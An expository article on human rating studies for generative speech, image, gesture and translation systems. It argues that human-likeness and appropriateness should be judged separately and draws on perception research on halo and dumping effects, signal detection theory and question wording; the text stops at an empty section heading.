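# Rating generated outputs for human-likeness and for appropriateness as two separate judgements

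## Two questions asked of a generated output

Generative systems include speech synthesisers that turn sentences into audio, image models that turn prompts into pictures, and gesture models that turn recordings of speech into arm and body movements for animated characters. Automatic measures exist for all of these outputs, but many researchers trust people more, so they play or show the outputs to raters and collect scores or choices. This work uses two terms from experimental psychology: a stimulus is one item that a rater sees or hears, and a condition is one source of stimuli, such as a particular system or a set of recordings of real people that shows how well a human does on the same material.

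Raters mostly answer one of two questions about a generated output. Human-likeness is how much the output seems like something a person made or did, and appropriateness is how well it fits its input or task. People who score both often let one judgement influence the other, so keeping them separate takes care.

### What the rater has to know

The two questions require different information. With the sound off, a viewer can still judge whether a character moves like a person, but they have to hear the speech to judge whether the movement fits it. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), a report on a contest between gesture-generating systems, therefore treats human-likeness as an unconditional quality and appropriateness as a conditional one.

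Those words belong to probability theory. Take an output $x$ and an input $c$. An unconditional model learns $p(x)$, how probable $x$ is among the things people produce. A conditional model learns $p(x \mid c)$, how probable $x$ is as a response to $c$. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, describe a neural network that generates raw audio one sample at a time and can do either job. Without an input, the probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its samples, each given the samples before it:

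$$p(x) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots$$

With an input, such as a text or the identity of a speaker, $c$ joins every factor:

$$p(x \mid c) = p(x_1 \mid c)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1, c)\, p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2, c) \cdots$$

Bayes' rule then splits the conditional probability in a way that matches the two questions rather well:

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

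The term $\log p(x)$ has no $c$ in it, and it is all that a rater without the input could respond to. The other term is large when the output points to its own input more strongly than one would expect by chance. An output can do well on either term and badly on the other. (This is only an analogy. Silence is a very probable stretch of audio and doesn't sound like anyone.)

Translation researchers have long made the same distinction, between fluency and adequacy. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that a reader can assess fluency largely from the translated text, while adequacy is a relation between the translation and its source. A fluent translation may drop a clause or change a name, and a reader who has only the translation may have no way to notice. A human translation is not a safe substitute for the source either. In their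 example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the human translator chose Mohan, a rater who checks other translations against that version will mark down one that chose Ravi, though the source allows both.

Gain and colleagues also tested COMET, an automatic metric that scores a translation using its source and a human reference. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced its source with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the mean score fell from 0.89 to 0.85. When they replaced the human reference instead, it fell to 0.43. A score that hardly changes when the input is replaced measures very little of how well the output fits that input, whatever the score is called, and the same would be true of a human rater's score.

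In *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) say that human-likeness and appropriateness are not truly separable in perception, because whether a movement looks natural depends on the context, and motion has to reach a certain quality before it can be appropriate at all. They still measure the two separately because developers often work on them through different design choices.

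### High on one, low on the other

*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* gives a simple example. Someone asks an image model for an elephant and gets a flawless picture of an ant. The opposite failure would be a picture that does show an elephant, but with smeared skin and five legs.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNet on 44 hours of recordings from 109 speakers, then gave it a speaker's identity but no text. It produced a smooth stream of non-existent words with realistic intonation and the speakers' breathing and mouth noises. The network could use only about the last 300 milliseconds of its own output, or two to three speech sounds, which partly explains why it didn't form longer coherent stretches. The babble is useless as a reading of any actual sentence. The developers describe it as natural-sounding, but they collected naturalness scores only for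 the version that reads text aloud, which got 4.21 out of 5 in US English against 4.55 for the best-quality human recordings.

Old rule-based synthesis has the opposite fault, because its speech sounds unnatural but is largely intelligible. Malisz, Henter and colleagues, in *Modern Speech Synthesis for Phonetic Sciences*, compared OVE, a synthesiser that builds speech from explicit rules, with natural recordings and four other kinds of synthetic speech. Twenty native English speakers rated naturalness from 0 to 100, and they rated OVE below any given alternative at least 99% of the time. In a separate task, twenty listeners heard a word in a fixed sentence and pressed a button to choose which of two similar words it was. They chose correctly 94% of the time with OVE and 97.4% with natural speech.

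Having only two buttons makes OVE seem slightly easier to understand than it is. A listener who misses a word still guesses right half the time, so 6% errors could mean that listeners failed to make out about 12% of the words. They also took longer to respond to OVE. But in the same study, listeners made practically the same proportion of errors (5.8%) with DCTTS, a neural text-to-speech system, even though they rated it as clearly more natural than OVE. That result is hard to fit onto a single scale of quality.

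Sometimes users don't mind speech that sounds robotic. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) gives the example of high-speed synthetic speech, which normally sounds unnatural but can stay intelligible and conveys information faster.

Some faults are borderline. For example, one version of WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong word in a sentence, which its developers counted as unnatural prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). But whether a stress is wrong depends on what the sentence means, and a listener without the script can still recover part of that input from the spoken words. Even when people judge speech from the output alone, their judgement is therefore less independent of the input than it is for a silent gesture clip.

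### The names in each field

| Field | Input | Names for human-likeness | Names for appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | text, sometimes the conversation so far | naturalness, quality | intelligibility, prosodic appropriateness |
| Images | text prompt | realism | match to the prompt |
| Gesture | speech | human-likeness, naturalness, realism, lifelikeness | appropriateness for speech, speech-gesture alignment, grounding |
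| Translation | source text | fluency | adequacy |
| Chat | conversation so far | fluency | appropriateness, helpfulness |

*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* explains the distinction between human-likeness and appropriateness by analogy with automatic metrics for images. Fréchet inception distance compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, without using the prompts. CLIP-based scores measure how closely an image matches its text.

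The names within one cell are not exact synonyms. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss et al., 2024) reports that gesture researchers may use "quality", "naturalness", "realism" and "lifelikeness" interchangeably, both in papers and in the instructions to raters. Raters in one study answer the question "Does the motion resemble a real human?", while raters in another choose the most believable motion. Some studies add a question about smoothness, which is a different property, since motion can be smooth without looking human.

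Appropriateness also has parts. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) has raters judge human-likeness, variety of motion and animation errors in muted clips. It then uses clips with sound to ask separately whether the gestures match the timing of the speech and whether they match its content. Intelligibility is narrower still, since a voice can make every word clear while delivering bad news in a cheerful tone.

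Chat is where the pair of axes covers least. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and sorted their criteria by what the rater compares the output with: nothing but itself, the input, a target answer, or some external standard. The first two groups correspond roughly to human-likeness and appropriateness. For dialogue, the criteria most distinctive of human evaluations were appropriateness and engagingness, while studies with AI models as judges gave more weight to helpfulness and the absence of toxic content. Fluency has dropped sharply as a criterion, probably because modern models nearly all write fluently. (A fluent reply can still read as unmistakably machine-made, so for current systems fluency is a weak stand-in for human-likeness.)

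### Sensitivity and response bias

Under any of these names, the data consist of people's reports about what they perceive. Psychophysics, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860, studies how physical differences, such as in loudness or the jerkiness of a movement, affect people's judgements. Its most useful lesson here is that every answer depends on both sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell stimuli apart, and response bias is how the person uses the available answers. For example, one rater says "human" unless something is clearly wrong, while another says it only when convinced.

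Suppose two raters hear clips one at a time and say whether each is human. Rater A says yes to 90% of the human clips and 60% of the generated ones. Rater B says yes to 40% and 10%. Going by A, the system fools people more often than not, and going by B it hardly ever does. The standard measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{yes to human}) - z(\text{yes to generated})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For A that gives 1.28 − 0.25, for B it gives −0.25 − (−1.28), and both come to 1.03. They hear the difference equally well and draw the line in different places.

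A rating scale has the same problem, but the listener has to set more boundaries. When a listener in the study by Malisz and colleagues set a slider to 30, in the band labelled "Poor", the rating reflected both what the listener heard and what they took "poor" to mean. The study's two-button task avoids most of this, because each press was right or wrong and the researchers balanced the order of the options so that a preference for one button would cancel out. When listeners score two qualities, both scores are ambiguous in this way. If a robotic voice gets a lower appropriateness score because of how it sounds, the listener may perceive the fit less well or may just have become stricter.

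### What one overall score hides

If one system scores 4.5 for human-likeness and 2.5 for appropriateness, and another scores the reverse, both average 3.5. Their developers can't tell from the average that the first system's output needs to fit its input better, while the second's needs to look or sound more human. Asking raters for a single overall rating is arguably worse, because each rater then decides how to weigh the two qualities, and that weighting isn't recorded.

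Real systems can do well on one judgement and poorly on the other. For their 2025 benchmark, Nagy and colleagues had raters compare the realism of silent clips from six gesture systems and from motion capture (recordings of real people's movements). They turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of comparisons. Motion capture came first with 1133, followed closely by the systems ConvoFusion with 1102 and RAG-Gesture with 1088. A separate test asked whether raters preferred a system's motion with its own speech or with speech from another clip, so 50% is chance. Motion capture reached about 74%, but ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture stayed near 50%, which means their convincing movements fitted their own speech no better than other speech. DiffuseStyleGesture came last on realism with 701, a rating at which raters should prefer motion capture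 about 92% of the time, yet it scored about 60% on fit, level with the best of the six systems.

A smaller study of speech supports the same conclusion. In *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, Iribe and Kumar (2025) report their company's own comparison of generated and human speech, in which 80 paid listeners each rated about 15 examples. When listeners heard the clips without context and were asked which "feels more like human speech", they showed no clear preference. When they were given the previous 90 seconds of conversation and asked which was "a more appropriate continuation", they consistently favoured the human recording. The context and the question changed together, so the study can't show which made the difference, but the first comparison alone would have suggested that the system matched human speakers.

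In translation, *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that rankings of systems by adequacy errors differed substantially from rankings by fluency errors. Which system is better therefore depends on how much weight each quality gets, and a single score includes a weighting that no one has to defend.

Researchers also treat a general score as evidence about one axis. In *RoboGesture* (2026), raters compared clips on rhythm, meaning, physical consistency and overall preference. The paper presents the win on overall preference as confirmation that viewers found the motion more natural and human-like, although raters were not asked about that. They could have preferred those clips because the gestures suited the words. Yang and colleagues found a similar practice in automatic evaluation, where researchers use general-purpose metrics as broad proxies for quality without specifying which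 dimension they mean.

Getting two usable scores takes several decisions, each of which limits the next. An evaluator first decides what the raters will see and hear and how to word each question, then picks a response format: category ratings, sliders or a forced choice between two stimuli. The next decision is how to keep one quality constant while measuring the other, for instance by showing the same motion with two different soundtracks. Raters need calibrating before the main data collection. Once the scores are in, the evaluator can test whether they are in fact separate, and report both, because under some theorems a system can improve on one quality only by giving up some of the other.

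## Why raters mix the two questions, and what perception theory predicts

A more human-looking clip can raise a rater's appropriateness score for several different reasons. Flavour researchers face the same problem, because people can report a stronger aroma when a matching taste accompanies it. *Effect of sugar and acid composition, aroma release, and assessment conditions*, a study of model wines, lists four explanations. The sugar or acid may physically change the aroma before it reaches the nose. Tasters may notice something they have no scale for and report it on another scale. They may misunderstand the difference between taste and aroma. Or they may be unable to tell two well-matched sensations apart.

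All of these have counterparts for generated outputs. If a character moves so jerkily that its gestures no longer land on the stressed words, the gestures do fit the speech less well, and a rater who marks them down has made no mistake. Another rater may use an appropriateness scale to complain about a robotic voice, or take "appropriate" to mean "good". Others may see lifelike movement as better timed. A second scale helps raters who have no other scale for their complaint, and clearer wording helps those who misread the question, but neither does much for raters who see lifelike movement as better timed.

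### Impressions in two dimensions

The measure $d'$ comes from signal detection theory, in which the same stimulus gives a slightly different impression each time and a person answers by comparing that impression with a cut-off. General recognition theory extends this to stimuli that vary in two or more ways. Soto, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*, explain it with faces that vary in gender and emotional expression. The theory applies in the same way to outputs that vary in realism and fit.

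Suppose a rater watches a clip of an animated character talking. The theory represents the rater's impression as a point on a plane, with perceived realism on the horizontal axis and perceived fit on the vertical axis. Each time the rater watches the clip, the point lands in a slightly different place. Over many viewings the points form a cloud, which the theory usually treats as a two-dimensional normal distribution (an ellipse, seen from above). The spread of the points along the vertical axis, ignoring their horizontal positions, is the marginal distribution of perceived fit.

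To judge whether the gestures fit the speech, the rater divides the plane with a line, called the decision bound, and answers "yes" when the impression falls above it. A five-point scale needs four such lines. If the rater also has to judge whether the gestures look human, a second line crosses the first and makes four regions, one of which is "looks human but doesn't fit".

The simplest useful experiment pairs lifelike motion and jerky motion each with its own speech and with speech from elsewhere, giving four stimuli. The two judgements can then fail to be independent in three ways.

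Perceptual independence is a property of a single stimulus. It holds if perceived realism and perceived fit vary independently over repeated viewings of one clip. It fails if the gestures seem better matched to the speech on the viewings when the character seems more alive, perhaps because the viewer happened to be watching the hands. The ellipse then tilts, and a rater's two scores for the same clip rise and fall together. The system's average score for fit doesn't change, because the marginal distribution stays the same.

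Fit is perceptually separable from realism if the distribution of perceived fit stays the same across stimuli that differ only in realism. Separability fails if, for example, two characters make the same gestures at the same moments, one smoothly and one with a tremor, and the smooth one seems better timed. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, distinguish a shift in the mean, as in this example, from a shift in the variance. The tremor might instead leave the average impression of timing unchanged but make impressions vary more from one viewing to the next.

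Decisional separability holds if the rater's bound, the amount of perceived fit required to judge an output appropriate, is the same at every level of realism. It fails if the two characters seem equally well timed but the rater is still more willing to rate the smooth one as appropriate.

A failure of perception and a failure of decision can produce exactly the same data. Suppose perceived fit has a standard deviation of 1, and the rater says "fits" whenever it exceeds 1. If the smooth clip and the shaky clip both average 1, each is rated "fits" half the time. Raising the smooth clip's average to 1.5 increases its rate to 69%, but so does leaving both averages at 1 and lowering the rater's cut-off to 0.5 for smooth clips.

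Including clips with the wrong speech helps somewhat to separate perception from decision. If realism changes how well raters tell right speech from wrong, so that $d'$ is larger for smooth clips, a moved cut-off can't be the whole explanation. But if realism raises the perceived fit of every clip by the same amount, the ratings look the same as they would with a more generous cut-off. For designs with four stimuli, Soto and colleagues recommend a model that they fit to all the participants' data at once. In 2017 they knew of no other way to separate perception from decision in such designs.

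Both kinds of failure can occur together. People tend to associate anger with men's faces and happiness with women's, and Fitousi (2021), in *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, found both perceptual and decisional sources for this. Some of the association could come from the faces themselves, because a lowered brow is a cue to both anger and maleness, and some from stereotypes about who gets angry. Realism and fit are plausibly linked in the same two ways. Good timing makes a gesture both look human and fit, and people may also expect a system that does well on one to do well on the other.

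### Garner's test for interference

The psychologist Wendell Garner devised a simpler test, which asks whether people can attend to one quality while another varies. Applied to fit, it would go like this. Raters sort clips as quickly as they can into those that match their speech and those that don't. In the baseline blocks every clip is equally realistic. In the filtering blocks, lifelike and jerky clips come in random order, and the raters have to ignore the difference. Garner interference is the cost of ignoring it:

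$$\text{interference} = \text{mean time (filtering)} - \text{mean time (baseline)}$$

The full test also includes blocks in which the two qualities change together, so that every matching clip is lifelike and every mismatching one is jerky. If raters respond faster in these blocks than in the baseline, they have gained from the redundancy. Garner called dimensions integral if they produce both the interference and the gain, and separable if they produce neither. Fitousi's example of an integral pair is hue and saturation, since people see a colour as a whole, and his example of a separable pair is shape and colour.

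Interference can run in only one direction. In one of the face experiments that Fitousi reviews, people sorted faces by gender just as well when the expression varied, but variation in gender interfered with their judgements of expression. The reason may be how hard each judgement is. In *The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive*, Yankouskaya, Humphreys and Rotshtein (2014) describe an experiment that varied how easily people could tell apart the identities and the expressions. When the expressions were hard to tell apart and the identities easy, identity interfered with judgements of expression. When the identities were hard and the expressions easy, expression interfered with judgements of identity. Interference ran both ways when both judgements were hard, and there was none when both were easy. The experimenters explained that people who find a judgement difficult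 use whatever other information is available.

If people perceive gestures the way they perceive faces, human-likeness should affect ratings of appropriateness more than the reverse. Most people can see at once that a movement is jerky, but they find it much harder to judge whether a gesture belongs with a sentence, even when the movements are a real person's.

The test isn't conclusive in either direction. Soto and colleagues point out that variation in the irrelevant quality can briefly distract people and slow their responses even if their perception of the relevant quality hasn't changed. Blunden and colleagues add that the filtering block usually contains four stimuli where the baseline has two, so people may slow down just because they have more stimuli to confuse. An absence of interference doesn't prove independence either. In another experiment that Fitousi reviews, people could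 ignore gender while sorting by emotion and ignore emotion while sorting by gender, yet they still responded faster to angry men and surprised women than to angry women and surprised men.

A better comparison uses only the filtering blocks. If fit is both perceptually and decisionally separable from realism, raters should judge fit correctly equally often for lifelike and jerky clips. In most Garner experiments, the task is so easy that people make very few errors, so researchers have to rely on response times. Response times are hard to interpret when a gesture takes three seconds to unfold, but judgements of fit are difficult enough for errors to be informative.

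### Halo and dumping

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, partly about army officers who had scored their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The scores for different qualities correlated too highly and too evenly to be plausible. One would expect intelligence, for example, to correlate more closely with leadership than with physique. Thorndike concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man as good or poor and let it influence every score, an effect he called halo.

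Two scores can correlate without a halo effect, because some systems really are better on both. Researchers therefore also look at residual halo, the correlation that remains after they allow for item quality and rater severity. Even then, the cause may be unclear. *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking*, a study of tortilla chips, acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of colour on perceived crunchiness and saltiness from a halo effect of liking the chips.

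Dumping, unlike the halo effect, happens when a scale is missing. Someone who notices that a drink is fruity, but has only a sweetness scale, may record the fruitiness as extra sweetness. Sensory scientists often call this "halo-dumping", which blurs a useful distinction between the two effects. Adding a fruitiness scale lets people record fruitiness separately, but it doesn't stop someone who loves the drink from scoring it high on both scales.

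### Strawberry, vanilla and sweetness

The best-known experiments on dumping are about taste. In *Both perceptual and conceptual factors influence taste-odor and taste-taste interactions* (1993), Frank, van der Klaauw and Schifferstein had twenty students drink small cups of sugar solution, some with a strawberry odour added, and rate them from 0 to 20. The odour had no taste of its own; in earlier tests, people who pinched their nostrils tasted nothing.

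When the students rated only sweetness, they rated the sugar solution sweeter with strawberry than without it. When they rated sweetness, sourness and fruitiness, strawberry made almost no difference to the sweetness rating. When they rated the total intensity of each drink and then divided that total among six qualities, strawberry lowered the sweetness rating. Because the total was fixed, any points for fruitiness had to be taken from other qualities, and Frank and colleagues think they were taken from sweetness.

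The pattern across the experiment's five odours also suggests dumping. The odours that added most to fruitiness when students had a fruitiness scale were the ones that added most to sweetness when they didn't. However, all the students did the tasks in the same order over nine sessions, simplest first, so they had also had more practice by the time they had more scales. A second experiment, on bitterness, partly addresses this problem because it included newcomers who did only the long version. Lemon odour again significantly lowered their bitterness ratings, while almond odour lowered them, but not significantly.

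People seem to dump a quality onto the scale for a similar one. Citric acid is sour, but it raised bitterness ratings when bitterness was the only scale and lowered them when raters had other scales too. Frank and colleagues suggest that sour and bitter tastes are both unpleasant and that people report the unpleasantness as bitterness. If so, there is no sharp line between dumping and the halo effect. Realism and fit don't resemble each other much as sensations, but both are ways for an output to be good, and that may be enough for raters to dump one onto the other's scale.

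Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, obtained a weaker result. Their panelists rated a sweetened drink repeatedly over 90 seconds, with or without an added flavour. The flavour raised sweetness ratings most when sweetness was the only scale, and still raised them, though less, when there was a flavour scale too. Using both scales in one session did not reduce dumping when panelists later had only one. The extra scale may also have had a drawback. In one of the studies, panelists gave plain sugar solution lower sweetness ratings when they had a flavour scale as well, perhaps because they felt they should record some flavour.

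Later accounts sometimes make this result look cleaner than it was. *The scent of attraction and the smell of success*, a review of how smells affect judgements of people, reports that the second scale eliminated the effect. It also reverses the direction, describing sweetness as spilling into fruitiness.

Most later work agrees with the weaker result, that some enhancement remains after accounting for dumping. Spence (2021), in *Factors affecting odour-induced taste enhancement*, concludes that several studies found sweetness enhancement even though people also rated fruitiness. In *Odor–Taste–Texture Interactions as a Promising Strategy to Tackle Adolescent Overweight*, teenagers rated puddings for vanilla flavour and sweetness. Among the overweight teenagers, the average sweetness rating rose from 5.3 without vanilla to 7.1 and 8.8 in the two puddings with it. The increase wasn't significant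 among those of normal weight. *Dynamic Instrumental and Sensory Methods Used to Link Aroma Release*, a review, also finds that smell affects taste among panelists whose training rules out dumping, provided the smell and taste go together. For example, a sardine aroma made weak salt solutions seem saltier, but a carrot aroma did not.

Timing also matters. In *Taste of breath*, a vanilla odour that reached the nose from the back of the mouth raised sweetness if it came after a sip, as it does in normal drinking, but not if it came before. Dumping alone doesn't easily explain this, since people could smell the vanilla in both cases.

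Wang, Bakke and colleagues (2019) used a matching test instead of rating scales in *Demonstrating cross-modal enhancement in a real food with a modified ABX test*. They tested sweetened skim milk and found that vanilla had a larger effect in the matching test than on ratings. Penn State's *Vanilla makes milk beverages seem sweeter* reports that the tasters didn't know the milk contained vanilla, and that the lead researcher suggested producers could cut the added sugar by 20 to 50% without anyone noticing.

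In *Influence of obesity on saltiness and sweetness intensity enhancement by odors* (Aveline, Leroy and colleagues, 2022), people ranked four drinks, with no ties. Three contained increasing amounts of sugar or salt, and the fourth contained the smallest amount plus an odour. Participants of normal weight ranked 9 of the 17 drinks with an odour significantly above the same drink without it. The paper reports 12 for obese participants, though two of those fell short of significance. In apple juice, the obese group ranked juice with 4% sugar and vanillin about the same as juice with 6% sugar and no vanillin.

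These results show that the effect doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale, but they don't rule out dumping. Someone who has to rank drinks by sweetness, and has no way to report vanilla, can still count the vanilla as sweetness.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when an extra scale makes the effect shrink. The usual interpretation is that part of the effect was never perceptual. Aveline and colleagues argue that the extra scales change what people taste, because having to separate a flavour into its parts disrupts the blending that makes vanilla taste sweet. Frank and colleagues decline to call either the larger or the smaller effect an artefact. They point out that a coffee drinker is normally asked only whether the coffee is too bitter, so ratings on a single scale may predict everyday reactions better. Similarly, a single question about fit may be a decent guide to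 how an audience will react to an animated character, though not to what its developers should fix.

Telling raters to keep qualities separate is a weak remedy for mixing them. In the bitterness experiment, Frank and colleagues gave people labelled samples of six other qualities, including almond, and told them to leave these out of their bitterness ratings. Almond odour still raised the ratings. That effect disappeared or reversed when people had a full set of scales, so some of it was probably dumping that the instruction had failed to stop. Sugar, by contrast, lowered the bitterness of quinine under every set of instructions and scales, as expected if the interaction happens before judgement begins. Expertise doesn't seem to help much either. Spence reports that neither chefs nor wine experts could discount smell when judging taste, though he also cites a study that points the other way.

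### When using realism is a sensible guess

Vanilla pods taste bitter. Vanilla nonetheless smells sweet to most people, and the usual explanation is that they have met it in ice cream and cola. Spence describes experiments in which a single pairing with sugar was enough to make an unfamiliar odour seem sweeter, although five days of sweetened chewing gum failed to do the same in another. (Learning may not be the whole story, because in the milk study by Wang and colleagues aromas that didn't go with sweetness raised it too.)

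Raters have probably learned that realism and fit go together, because nearly every human gesture they have seen came from an actual person and went with what that person was saying. A sensible rater who is unsure whether a gesture fits would therefore treat its realism as evidence that it does.

An example with invented numbers shows how much. Let $F$ be a clip's true fit and $R$ its realism, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In the rater's experience, the two correlate at 0.5. The rater sees realism clearly but sees only a noisy version of fit, $Y = F + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$.

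From realism alone, the rater's best guess at the fit is $0.5R$, and the variance left over is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The rater then averages this guess with the observed fit $Y$, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance:

$$\hat F = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + \sigma^2}\,Y + \frac{\sigma^2}{0.75 + \sigma^2}\,(0.5R)$$

| Noise variance on fit | Weight on observed fit | Weight on realism |
|---|---|---|
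| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Suppose two clips have the same observed fit, but one is one standard deviation above average in realism and the other is one below. At the lower noise level, the rater scores the more realistic clip 0.25 higher for fit. At the higher noise level, the gap is 0.75. If the rater can't perceive fit at all, the estimate becomes $0.5R$, so the "fit" score is just half the realism score.

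Given the rater's experience, these estimates have the smallest possible average squared error. But they depend on a correlation that generative systems break. ConvoFusion, for example, produces convincing but poorly matched gestures, so experience with real people misleads raters about systems like it.

The arithmetic is the same whether raters combine human-likeness and appropriateness in perception or when deciding on a rating. They might be able to stop on request, but only if the combining happens in the decision.

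### Five predictions

1. A single scale invites dumping. If raters can score only appropriateness, some will use that scale to report a robotic voice or a melted hand. A second scale for human-likeness should reduce this. Going by the taste experiments, it may not remove all of the influence, and it could introduce a smaller distortion of its own if raters feel obliged to divide a fixed amount of praise between the two.

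2. An instruction to ignore one axis can't undo a perceptual interaction. It may persuade a rater to apply the same cut-off to lifelike and jerky clips. It can't make two clips look equally well timed to someone who sees a difference.

3. A forced choice between different systems doesn't remove conflation. It does get rid of differences in how generously people use a scale, but when one clip looks more human than the other, realism still counts in its favour. In the illustration, a lead of 2 in realism cancels out a lead of a third of a point in observed fit at the lower noise level, and a lead of 3 points at the higher one.

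4. Holding realism constant within a pair does remove its pull on the choice. If both clips show the same movement, or equally lifelike ones, realism adds the same amount to each side and drops out of the comparison, whatever weight the rater gives it. Researchers who compare a gesture system's motion with its own and with other speech rely on this. Jerkiness can still hide the fit, though, so a jerky system may end up closer to 50% than a smooth one whose gestures fit equally well.

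5. Conflation grows as fit gets harder to perceive. It should be small when the prompt asks for an elephant and the picture shows an ant, and larger when raters have to decide whether a shrug suits a sentence. The face experiments point the same way.

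## What to show raters and what to ask them

An evaluator can keep appropriateness out of the human-likeness score by hiding the input, for example by playing a gesture clip without sound, showing a picture without its prompt, or showing a reply without the question. Raters can't mark a picture down for ignoring a prompt they haven't seen. Human-likeness can always affect the appropriateness score, though, because raters can't judge whether gestures fit a sentence without seeing how the character moves.

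### Leaving out the input

*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* gives several reasons for rating human-likeness on silent video. With sound, raters may respond to the speaker, for instance to how likeable or high-status the voice seems. They may also follow the words instead of the movement, as people did in an earlier study of mimicry between characters. Hearing speech can also change how a gesture looks to them.

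What people see can change what they hear. In the McGurk effect, the best-known example, someone who is played the sound "ba" while watching lips say "ga" may hear "da". Hand movements can also affect hearing. *Audiovisual Perception of Lexical Stress* reports that moving a talker's hand beat (a simple up-and-down movement) to a different syllable changed the proportion of words that listeners heard as stressed on the first syllable by about 0.2. *From "I dance" to "she danced" with a flick of the hands* found the effect in Spanish too, though people differed in how susceptible they were. Raters who judge only a character's voice should therefore hear it without the picture.

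Ye, McQueen and Bosker (2025), in *Effect of auditory cues to lexical stress on the visual perception*, tested how hearing influences sight. Twenty-one Dutch speakers watched a man say a two-syllable word while moving his hand down and up. The experimenters shifted the video so that the hand reached its lowest point up to 200 milliseconds before or after the peak in pitch on the stressed syllable. The participants then heard the sound again without the picture and pressed the space bar when they thought the hand had reached that point. They placed it around 60% closer to the pitch peak than it really was, so a gesture that was 100 milliseconds late would seem about 40 milliseconds late.

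Participants pressed the bar while listening to the word, so some may just have been tapping along with the stress. A second experiment used a forced choice instead. When the gesture fell midway between two syllables, people tended to see it on the syllable that sounded more strongly stressed.

Speech can make badly timed movement look better timed than it is, which is a good reason to run a human-likeness test without sound. The sound has to stay on in an appropriateness test, so raters will miss some small timing errors, but an audience would miss them too.

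Raters don't need to see everything. Nagy and colleagues masked the character's face in case unrelated facial movement distracted people. They used complete sentences lasting 7 to 12 seconds, because shorter clips too often contained no gestures and longer ones were hard to watch closely throughout. They also removed recordings of real people with visible motion-capture glitches, because ratings of the human condition would otherwise have partly reflected the recording equipment.

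Muting removes context that can affect how human a movement looks. A sweeping arm movement may look odd in silence but ordinary when the character is heard arguing. A silent test therefore measures only whether the movement looks human by itself, not whether the character will seem human in use. An evaluator who wants to measure that as well can run another test with sound, but should report the result as an overall impression.

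### Choosing the words

Small changes in wording can change people's answers. In the standard example from survey research, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions of opinion are more sensitive to wording than questions of fact, and whether a movement looks human is at least partly a matter of opinion.

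Nagy and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on gesture generation that appeared at leading graphics and computer-vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. Ten papers used "natural" to describe the quality of the movement, five used "human-like", five "smooth", five "diverse" and four "realistic", with some using more than one. The survey found that researchers didn't choose these words to fit the type of character, even though "realistic" suits a photorealistic character better than a cartoon.

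"Natural" is the most popular word and probably the vaguest. It can mean lifelike or unforced, but it can also mean suited to the situation, as in "the natural thing to say", which mixes appropriateness into the rating. In audio, it can also describe tone colour. *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023) lists "natural" among the words that explain one end of a tone colour scale, with "thin" and "muffled" at the other, so a real person on a bad phone line would sound unnatural in this sense.

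"Human-like" expresses the right comparison, but if the character looks like a robot, raters may judge its body instead of its movement. "Realistic" may lead them to judge the skin and lighting. "Smooth" is more specific, and developers can easily add smoothness. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* describes a contest in which the teams' most common post-processing was smoothing the raw output, so a question about smoothness would partly reward that post-processing. "Diverse" is hard to apply to a single ten-second clip.

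The problem also arises with text. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) had raters judge naturalness by asking "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" The question is concrete, but it excludes the many people who write in a second language. The same raters also judged "overall quality" in terms of grammar and fluency, which is nearly the same question.

Looking human is also different from looking good. Real people fidget, abandon gestures halfway and let their arms hang, while an animator can produce movement that is more graceful than most people's. The gesture contest asked "How human-like does the gesture motion appear?" but labelled the answers from "Bad" to "Excellent". Raters scored some generated motion as significantly more human-like than recordings of real people, which is strange if they took the question literally. Nagy and colleagues suggest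 that glitches in the recordings may explain it. The labels may have contributed too, because a rater who sees "Excellent" can easily start judging how good the movement is. Nagy and colleagues' own question, "In which video does the character gesture more like a real person?", makes that confusion less likely.

Questions about fit vary just as much. Of the 26 papers, twelve asked about meaning, ten about rhythm and three about style, while six didn't specify a kind of fit. The contest asked which motion best matched the speech "both in terms of rhythm and intonation and in terms of meaning". A rater who thinks one clip matches better in rhythm and the other in meaning has to decide privately which matters more.

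Nagy and colleagues ask one general question, "In which video do the character's movements fit the speech better?", and then have raters tick their reasons, which could be rhythm and timing, emphasis on the right parts, content, emotion, or something else. The ticked reasons show what the rater had in mind, though they don't settle how a rater should weigh rhythm against meaning. "Fit" is safer than "appropriate", which can make people think about manners.

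### One scale at a time or both together

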